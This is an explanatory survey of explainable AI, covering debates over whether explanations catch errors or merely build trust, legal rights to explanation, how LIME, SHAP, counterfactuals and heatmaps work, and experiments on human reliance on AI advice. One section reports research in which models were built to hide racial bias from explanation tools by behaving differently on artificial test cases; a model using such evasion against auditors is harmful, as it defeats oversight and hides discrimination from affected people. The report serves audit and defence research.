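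Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that interpretable models are often about as accurate as other models when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age or income. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts that takes more than 130 factors. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) and about 3% with three.

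Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin believes that people can catch errors by reading a model, but that it is a mistake for laws to require only an explanation.

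Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations added afterwards, at least for some data. If an explanation shows that a model treated a blood test result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. Developers can also use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. Rudin concedes that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed that one network had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which is a clue to the equipment rather than the disease.

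### Explanations mostly produce trust

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam described current methods of explaining medical AI as a "false hope". According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but doubt their use in single cases, because the user often cannot judge whether an explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor cannot know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same pixels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a talk in which Ghassemi argued that explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems.

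Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, make a broader case against requiring explanations for medical black boxes. Like Rudin, they stress that the explanation comes from a second model, which developers fit to the black box's predictions rather than to patients' outcomes. They say it gives users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation. After an accident, such explanations could obscure the cause, particularly in a product that combines several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation.

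Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. An explanation of a single output from a complex model is an approximation, so it may not give the real reason.
2. The user usually cannot tell whether it does.
3. A plausible explanation makes users more confident in the output, whether the output is right or wrong.

Users will then follow more advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The second row of the earlier table shows this case, in which accuracy rose and users caught fewer errors.

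*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, suggests that better methods may not solve the problem. Explanations that are faithful to a complex model are too detailed for most users to follow, and simplifying them leaves out or distorts what the model did. This is less of a problem for developers, who have the time and training to study the details.

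Babic and colleagues support the third premise, a claim about behaviour, with general psychology. They note that people build misleading stories from fragments, reason badly about probabilities and defer too much to automated processes. This makes the premise plausible, but only experiments with AI explanations can show how large the effect is.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials instead of explanations. These trials would test how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They argue that doctors could use medical AI the way many already prescribe approved drugs, without knowing the details of the trials behind them. Cinà and colleagues answer that AI systems are more like X-ray machines, which only trained people may operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also note that trials are slow and expensive and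 often include unrepresentative patients.

Cinà and colleagues respond to the worry about psychological biases with an analogy. They say that researchers often misuse *p*-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, but that this is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. The analogy is a fair defence of letting trained people use explanations, but a weaker defence of a law that requires explanations for everyone, including people who will misread them.

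Lawyers have applied a version of the argument to affected people, who may accept decisions they could have challenged. Edwards and Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that individuals can protect themselves with information that most of them lack the time and expertise to use. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, fears that explanations will calm people without giving them what they need to contest a decision. He argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling made this more likely because it lets companies, which have an interest in avoiding accountability, withhold their mathematical formulas from the people affected and choose what to explain. The ruling also sends disputes over trade secrets to overburdened authorities and courts, which gives companies an easy way to delay.

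Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes too far, since the ruling requires explanations to be faithful. But it is close to the truth in practice, because recipients have no general way to verify that an explanation is faithful.

Engelfriet (2025) argues in *An Uninterpretable Right* that the problem lies in the models themselves. A legal explanation is supposed to identify what caused a decision and what justified it, but most modern machine learning systems work by statistical inference and cannot meaningfully supply either. He calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading, though he accepts that explanations may help auditors. His objection would hold even if a company described its model perfectly because, as Górski argued about credit, an explanation is not a justification.

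### It depends on the cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's advice. They compare useful explanations to solutions of puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match may take a very long time, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border.

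Explanations of the same form can differ greatly in how well they let a reader check an answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review may not show whether the critic liked the film, because a critic can praise the special effects at length and then call the film terrible.

On this view, faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. If a model guessed Einstein's birthplace and then searched for a sentence to support the guess, the sentence would misrepresent how the model reached its answer but would still prove the answer correct. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful, but would give the user almost no help in checking whether the answer is right.

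Explanations that describe the model's reasoning can sometimes expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A correct answer can also come with a bad reason, and the user may then wrongly reject the answer. Even a user who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

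No explanation can let a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend, or a loan officer verify that a borrower will default, because these outcomes depend partly on future events. Many of the decisions covered by explanation requirements rest on such predictions. If Fok and Weld are right, the judge or loan officer may gain little from better explanations, though a borrower could still use one to find a mistake in the data.

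Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, often a subconscious one, in which people weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit of being right. Few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake could have serious consequences. The paper argues that people check an AI's answer only when the effort seems worthwhile, and that some explanations greatly reduce that effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation should therefore do little to reduce overreliance.

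To see how the trade-off works, suppose a right answer is worth 60 minutes of a doctor's effort and a wrong one is worth nothing. The doctor has three choices: do the task alone, which takes 30 minutes and always gives the right answer; accept the AI's advice at once; or check the explanation and do the task only if the advice turns out to be wrong. The table gives the average value of each choice in minutes, after subtracting the time spent.

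| What the doctor does | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 48 | 58.8 |
| Do the task alone | 30 | 30 |
| Check an explanation that takes 10 minutes | 44 | 49.4 |
| Check an explanation that takes 2 minutes | 52 | 57.4 |

With the 80% accurate model, the two-minute explanation makes checking the best choice, while the ten-minute one leaves the doctor better off accepting everything. With the 98% accurate model, even two minutes is too long. If *p* is the model's accuracy, *B* the value of a right answer and *T* the time the task takes, checking beats blind acceptance when it takes less than

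(1 − *p*)(*B* − *T*).

That comes to 6 minutes for the weaker model and 36 seconds for the better one. An explanation that prevents overreliance on today's model may therefore no longer work once the model improves, unless the stakes rise or checking becomes faster. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals whether the advice is right, which is rarely true in medicine.

Fok and Weld accept that relying on an AI can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is clearly sensible, but the usual definition counts it as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. They would rather ask whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right. They also note that where a law requires a human to take part in decisions that an AI makes better alone, an explanation that simply increases trust can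 bring the pair's accuracy closer to the AI's own.

Fok and Weld admit that their theory may look self-evident. It could also become circular if researchers called an explanation checkable only after finding that it had helped. To test the theory fairly, researchers need to measure how quickly and reliably people can check an explanation before measuring its effect on reliance.

### Explanations are owed to the people affected

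The views so far judge explanations by how well someone decides with them. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead from the position of the person whom an institution judges. The argument has these steps:

1. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, which means understanding decisions about their lives and being able to respond to them.
2. This interest matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.
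3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
4. Protecting it requires explanations of the rules behind a decision, covering both how they produced the result and what justifies them.
5. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to an explanation, and the argument applies even when the decision is correct. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant for having lived in the country for only a year, and recent arrivals do default more often. The prediction may be sound, but the applicant can still object that the rule is unfair to refugees, and can do so only if the lender reveals the rule.

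Legal scholars have added other purposes. Kaminski argues that giving people reasons not only helps correct mistakes but also lets them judge whether a decision was justified and shows them respect. The GDPR allows people to contest automated decisions, and *The explanation dialogues* (2025) says an explanation appears to be a precondition for doing so. The paper also cites Kaminski and Urban on a weakness in the GDPR, which sets a general standard for contesting decisions but no specific procedures that companies must follow.

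Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that describing a model's rules does not show why those are the rules. To hold a lender to account for using length of residence, an applicant or regulator would need a record of why the lender chose that factor, what alternatives it considered and how it tested them. On this view, a heatmap or list of factors is only a small part of what an institution should provide.

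Critics reply that a right to explanation gives people little to contest if the explanation cannot reveal errors. Suppose a lender tells a borrower that it refused a loan because of 4,000 euros of debt, when the model actually based the refusal on the borrower's address. The borrower pays off the debt, applies again and is refused again. The false explanation has cost the borrower money and hidden the rule most worth challenging. Metikoš accepts that people can value taking part in a procedure even when it does not change the result, but warns that this leaves them open to manipulation.

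This is a strong reply to a right that any plausible explanation would satisfy. It is a weaker reply to a right to a true explanation, because an applicant who learns the real rule can challenge it whether or not the model made a mistake. People who hold this view therefore need explanations to be faithful, even if they don't reduce overreliance among doctors or judges. Metikoš wants courts to read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring interpretable models and as much access as possible for outside critics. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception to their own argument. For a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines to patients, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

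In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. If a shop's software wrongly denies a customer a small discount, for instance, the customer may need only a quick correction.

### Where the views disagree

The views disagree mainly on four points. Each cell below gives a finding that would count against the view at the top of its column.

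| Point in dispute | Explanations catch errors | Explanations mostly produce trust | It depends on the cost of checking | Explanations are owed to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are explanations faithful? | They often misstate what the model used, and readers cannot tell | Explanations of single outputs are reliably faithful, and users can confirm this | Faithful explanations help even when users cannot verify the answer | People often receive false reasons and cannot discover it |
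| Do people catch more errors with them? | Users override no more wrong advice than without them | Users override more wrong advice and no more right advice | Explanations that are quick to check do not reduce overreliance, or slow ones reduce it just as much | People given reasons get no more wrong or unfair decisions overturned |
| Does the recipient's expertise matter? | Experts miss harmful patterns as often as novices do | Experts reliably see through misleading explanations | People who lack the knowledge to check an answer benefit as much as those who have it | Ordinary people cannot use the reasons even with help |
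| Would another requirement do better? | Testing finds the same faults without anyone reading the model | Trials and monitoring miss serious faults that explanations reveal | Another measure reduces overreliance more without making checking easier | Review by a person, without reasons, protects people equally well |

Studies of faithfulness need to separate interpretable models from models whose explanations are added afterwards. If the added explanations often turned out to be false, that would weaken Cinà and colleagues' defence of them but strengthen Rudin's case for interpretable models. Fok and Weld could largely accept that result, because they care about whether the user can verify the answer.

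Experiments that test whether explanations help people catch errors provide the most direct evidence in the dispute over trust, but their results will depend on who receives the explanation. If a study found that doctors followed more wrong advice when it came with explanations, that would be strong evidence against giving those explanations to doctors during treatment. It would not show that developers should stop using them to look for faults like the asthma rule, and it would have little bearing on whether a refused borrower deserves reasons.

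Expertise could also help or hinder people in judging explanations. A radiologist knows enough to recognise an absurd explanation, but may also find it easier to invent a medical reason for a misleading one. Afroogh and colleagues argue that current explanations serve developers better than end users. If they are right, the same requirement could improve safety when the explanation goes to an auditor and reduce it when it goes to a busy doctor.

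The pneumonia project is the hardest case for those who would rely on testing instead of explanations. Testing the model on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the dangerous rule. A trial that let the model send patients home might have exposed it, but only after some asthma patients had gone without intensive care. Those who favour explanations have a similar problem, because nobody knows how many harmful patterns experts have read without recognising them.

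## Whether an explanation shows what the model did

The doctors who recognised the asthma rule as dangerous were reading rules a program had learned. The explanations borrowers and doctors receive often come from a second program instead. It runs the model on altered versions of a case, records how the output changes and summarises the pattern. This method works on almost any model, including one a company keeps secret.

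### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one output at a time. Suppose a model has labelled a photo "wolf". LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the photo into patches. (For a text, the parts would be words.)
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
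3. Run the model on every copy and record how strongly it favours "wolf".
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts these outputs from the presence or absence of a few patches, perhaps ten.

The patches with the largest weights make up the explanation. If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the weighted sum's prediction of it, LIME looks for the *g* that makes this total smallest:

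total error = Σ closeness(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The weighted sum only has to match the model near this one photo. A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. If it doesn't, no weighted sum will match it closely even there. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for the model's label. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia photos "retro". No single patch makes a photo sepia, so greying out patches could not reveal what the model responded to.

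LIME's developers tested it on small decision trees and regressions that judged product reviews using at most ten words from each review. They already knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them. This is a good result, but these models were simple enough to understand without LIME. For a large neural network, nobody has a similar set of correct answers to check LIME against. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also points out that LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give somewhat different weights.

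### Sharing out a score

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and debt. The program fixes one or both at the applicant's own values and averages the model's score over other applicants' values for any input it hasn't fixed.

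| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.40 |
| Debt only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If the program adds income first, income lowers the score by 0.10 and debt then lowers it by another 0.20. If it adds debt first, debt lowers the score by 0.05 and income by 0.25. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

income = (−0.10 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.175

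debt = (−0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.125

Together they make up the whole change of −0.30. For a model with *d* inputs, the value of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [|*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*J* with *j*) − *v*(*J*)]

where *J* runs over every set of the other inputs, |*J*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*J*) is the average score with those inputs fixed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible sets, so programs usually estimate the values.

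Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a contribution from each input, only this one has three desirable properties, including that the contributions add up to the model's actual output. The values show what moved the score, but they don't show whether the score is right. Income would still get −0.175 and debt −0.125 if this applicant would have repaid the loan, or if the bank had recorded someone else's debt by mistake.

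The two numbers also don't show how the inputs work together. Income alone lowers the score by 0.10 and debt alone by 0.05, so half of the 0.30 drop happens only because the applicant has both a low income and a high debt. A second model in which this income always lowered the score by 0.175 and this debt always lowered it by 0.125 would give the applicant the same score and the same explanation. But if the applicant's debt were replaced with other people's debts, the average score would be 0.40 under the first model and 0.325 under the second. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt would want to know which model the bank uses.

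### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with the GDPR in mind. A program looks for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) such that decision(*x*′) ≠ decision(*x*)

Here *x* is the real applicant and *x*′ is an altered one. The program tries altered applicants, keeps those the model approves, and searches for ones closer to *x*. In practice it often uses an approximate search, which finds a close one rather than the closest.

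The answer depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20,000 euros, and an applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 14,000 falls 4,000 short. The smallest change by straight-line distance is 2,000 more income and 2,000 less debt. A program designed to change as few inputs as possible would report either 4,000 more income or 4,000 less debt. All three answers are true, and whoever sets up the program decides which one the applicant hears.

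Anyone who can run the model can quickly check a counterfactual, which is an advantage over LIME and SHAP. However, a true counterfactual can still miss an important mistake. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. For example, a bank's records on an applicant might wrongly include a default by someone else with the same name. If the easiest route to approval is a higher income, the counterfactual will mention income but not the default.

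Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of their own changes on the model. The applicant could then remove the default and see whether the answer changed. But the applicant would have to know that the default was on file, so this works best if the bank also discloses the data it used.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Early doubts about faithfulness came from tests of heatmaps. In one of two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. Of the popular methods they tested, simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed, as did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM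 barely changed.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photo.

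*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result, finding that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore work on another. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that it marks what the model used.

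### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into such disagreements in their daily work. There is no agreed way to tell which explanation is right, so if one method attributes a loan decision to income and another attributes it to debt, the bank may simply pick one.

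Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. LIME estimates how the output responds to changes near the case, while SHAP compares the case with an average. An applicant's very low income could explain most of the gap from the average even if a small raise would not change the output.

Even a single method can give several answers. In a points table, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average, so the main reason in the earlier refusal-notice example depends on which group the lender chooses.

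*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may help if the training makes the model simpler. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The freedom to choose an explanation matters most when the explainer has something to gain. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider a company that wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can challenge. They argue that no uniquely correct explanation exists, so the company can find harmless ones without tampering with any method. A lender could try several methods and comparison groups, then send the applicant whichever result is least likely to cause a complaint. Each explanation might be defensible on its own, which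 would make the practice hard to punish.

### Hiding a biased model

A dishonest company could go further and design the model to mislead the explanation program. LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that judged real defendants on race alone but used an irrelevant factor, unrelated to race, for cases that looked artificial.

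The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. LIME ranked the irrelevant factor as the most important one for every defendant in the test set, although race had determined every decision. The method worked less well on SHAP, but in most cases SHAP still did not rank race first. The researchers got similar results with a model that based its decisions about German loan applicants on gender.

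The study shows that such deception is possible, not that any lender or court supplier has attempted it. It also suggests that auditors can defend against it by comparing a model's decisions on real people by race or gender. The models in the study were as biased as a model can be, so this comparison would have exposed the bias at once, while someone who relied on the explanations would have missed it.

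### Finding cues that nobody expects

Even honest developers may not know what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues reported an encouraging result after deliberately training a bad model on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with patches highlighted by LIME. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow from looking twice. Snow is also easy to see, and nearly half the students had suspected it before seeing any explanation.

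Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, adding a false cue to the images of one class. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that these models relied on the cue by adding it to other images and checking that the models' answers changed.

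They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median rating for flawed models, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as "stripes" | 3 | 2 |
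| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed models. Some of the caution was misplaced. Unwarned people who saw influential training images gave sound models a 3 as well, so the images did not help them tell sound models from flawed ones. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores did somewhat better, giving sound models a median of 4.

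Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When an image contained the tag, they tended to highlight it even if the model did not use it, so an auditor might wrongly fault a sound model. No method reliably revealed the blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. But a measurable difference between two sets of explanations is useful in an audit only if the auditor notices it and knows what it means.

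This helps explain why a heatmap revealed the heart-monitor leads in the chest X-ray example. The leads were visible in the image the researchers examined, and anyone who knew X-rays could see that they were irrelevant. A blur, or a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, would be much harder to recognise.

### What a single explanation can prove

In 2025 and 2026, researchers moved from showing that particular methods fail to asking what any explanation of a single output could establish. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues give a mathematical answer for data in tables. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases.

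By this definition, SHAP values give the recipient no information if the model could be a decision tree of any size. For any handful of other applicants, and any combination of approvals and refusals for them, some tree would make exactly those decisions while giving the original applicant the same score and the same SHAP values. The paper proves a similar result for counterfactuals when the model could be any smooth function. Adding explanations of a few other cases does not change these results.

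The same methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple or stable, for example that its tree has only a few levels or that its score cannot jump when an input changes slightly. The proofs suggest that a company should supply evidence of how simple or stable its model is along with the explanation. They do not show that every explanation in use is worthless, because real models are not arbitrary.

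*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says the instability Babic and colleagues described, in which a tiny change to the input produces a very different explanation, is unavoidable whenever a simple model stands in for a complex one. Afroogh and colleagues argue that such a stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But LIME can at least measure how well its weighted sum matches the model on the altered copies, and a company could report that figure. Slack and colleagues showed, though, that a good match on these artificial cases does not guarantee one on real people.

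Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a faithful explanation may not show that a decision was wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a bank would have approved an applicant who earned one euro more. The two cases should surely get the same answer, so the model has made a mistake, but the mistake could be approving the slightly richer applicant. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This is absurd, but the model might be wrong about larger loans and right about the one requested. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when people's common sense is correct, these methods reveal only an error near the case. Since most models make errors somewhere, that is not enough to overturn a decision.

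They propose three better kinds of evidence:

- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that a recorded fact is wrong and that the model would approve the corrected application.
- **Missing evidence.** A student whom software has accused of cheating produces dated drafts that the software never saw.
- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains other models in the same way, and some of them reach the opposite decision.

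The last of these works because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from. If seven of ten equally good models refuse an applicant and three approve, at least three of the ten are wrong, whichever answer is right. A lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. The applicant's result therefore depended partly on luck, but the refusal may still have been correct. The applicant has a much stronger case if the data was incorrect.

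Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this evidence, and that the usual explanations alone should not count as compliance. The Court of Justice has not gone that far, and in *Dun & Bradstreet* it accepted that a counterfactual might be enough. Lenders would also object to the cost of training extra models and the risk that repeated queries expose trade secrets, as the paper acknowledges.

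### Models that are their own explanation

Interpretable models avoid the problem of faithfulness, as Rudin argued, and Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But people cannot always follow a faithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of factors, even if they can see every weight. *The explanation dialogues* similarly notes that laypeople may not understand models that experts class as interpretable. In the same study, legal experts reviewed several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values, and found them hard to understand and lacking in information, although only nine experts completed the questionnaire.

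Images and text are a more serious obstacle. Unlike income, the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, and a rule about thousands of pixels would be unreadable. Developers can make part of the process readable instead. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that people can interpret patch by patch. Its heatmaps changed considerably when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed the test that Guided Backpropagation had failed. But a doctor who knows that a patch counted towards "melanoma" still doesn't know whether the model responded to the mole's border, its colour or a ruler beside it.

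Words are easier to read than pixels, but a word's effect depends on the words around it, as when "good" follows "not". Language models can also write out their reasoning, though that text may not match what produced the answer.

Other researchers examine the parts of a complex model directly. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial intelligence* describes methods for finding what individual artificial neurons respond to. Researchers hope to use them to check automatically whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, the checklist of warning signs that doctors use for moles. This would answer the question about the mole that a heatmap leaves open, but it requires access to the model's internals. An affected person will not have that access, and a regulator may have to demand it.

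### What a regulator can infer

A regulator's position depends mostly on what else it has besides the explanation.

| What the regulator has | What it can establish | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | Whether it is clear, fits the decision and admits to an unlawful factor | Whether it is true of the model |
| The ability to run the model | Whether a counterfactual holds, and whether the stated method reproduces the attributions | Whether the company picked the most harmless of several true explanations |
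| Records of many real decisions | Whether groups of people get different results | Why the results differ |
| An interpretable model | How its rules produce each result | Whether the rules are accurate or lawful |

An explanation that lists a suspicious factor is more useful to a regulator than one that lists only harmless factors. If an attribution shows that address counted heavily against an applicant, the regulator has good reason to investigate, though it could be a false alarm. The regulator learns very little when address does not appear, because the model may have relied on it anyway, or the company may have chosen a method or comparison group that put it further down the list.

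A regulator that wants to verify an explanation should therefore ask which method, settings and comparison group the company used, and whether it tried others. It should also choose the test cases itself, preferably from real past applications, because a model like Slack's could behave well on anything that looks artificial. Rerunning those applications and comparing the results with the decisions people actually received would also show whether the inspected model is the one the company used.

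## Whether explanations help people catch errors in controlled experiments

Even a faithful explanation may not help people notice a wrong answer. Researchers usually test this by giving two groups AI advice and adding explanations for only one. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. People with explained advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw AI advice without explanations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

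### How large the average effect is

A meta-analysis, which combines earlier studies statistically, needs a common unit because the studies use different tasks and scores. Haag's unit is

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary, was 11.5 percentage points in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on used-car prices by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues. On that scale, 0.52 standard deviations is about 6 points and 0.09 is about 1 point. With an effect of 0.09, someone who would have made 70 correct decisions out of 100 would make 71 with explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would score higher than a random person without them about 52.5% of the time.

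Even this small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or researchers dropping participants after the experiment began. The estimated effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is about half a percentage point on the used-car scale, and Haag could not distinguish it from zero.

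In an earlier and smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar average effect, a non-significant 0.07 across nine articles. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations might help a great deal and others do real harm. Haag's larger collection suggests that such cases are uncommon, since most of the variation came from 5 of the 68 comparisons and the average hardly changed without them. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance.

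Haag counted correct decisions, so the analysis cannot show whether people caught more errors. The small gain in accuracy could have come from people rejecting more wrong advice or from following all advice more often.

### What people do with wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the AI more will improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, who classified beer and book reviews and answered questions from the American law school admission test.

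People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added nothing to this gain. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that the comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. This is a demanding comparison, because people can use a low confidence score to spot an error without an explanation. The explanations were no better than that score, which is much easier to provide.

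Mishra and colleagues published the rates for right and wrong advice separately. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars whether the prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already judged the listings. GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two assessments, one based on the photos and one on details such as mileage and age. Half of those who saw these assessments, and half of those who didn't, received written explanations.

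| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Averaged over both displays, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. That fall could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of roughly 4, so the experiment does not show that explanations made people worse at catching errors, but it does make a large improvement unlikely. Both override rates are worse than the 50% that someone would have reached by ignoring the AI and tossing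 a coin.

The first and last rows of the table show that accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's average. By the earlier formula, following right advice more often added 7.2 points (0.75 × 9.6), and following wrong advice more often subtracted 2.1 (0.25 × 8.4).

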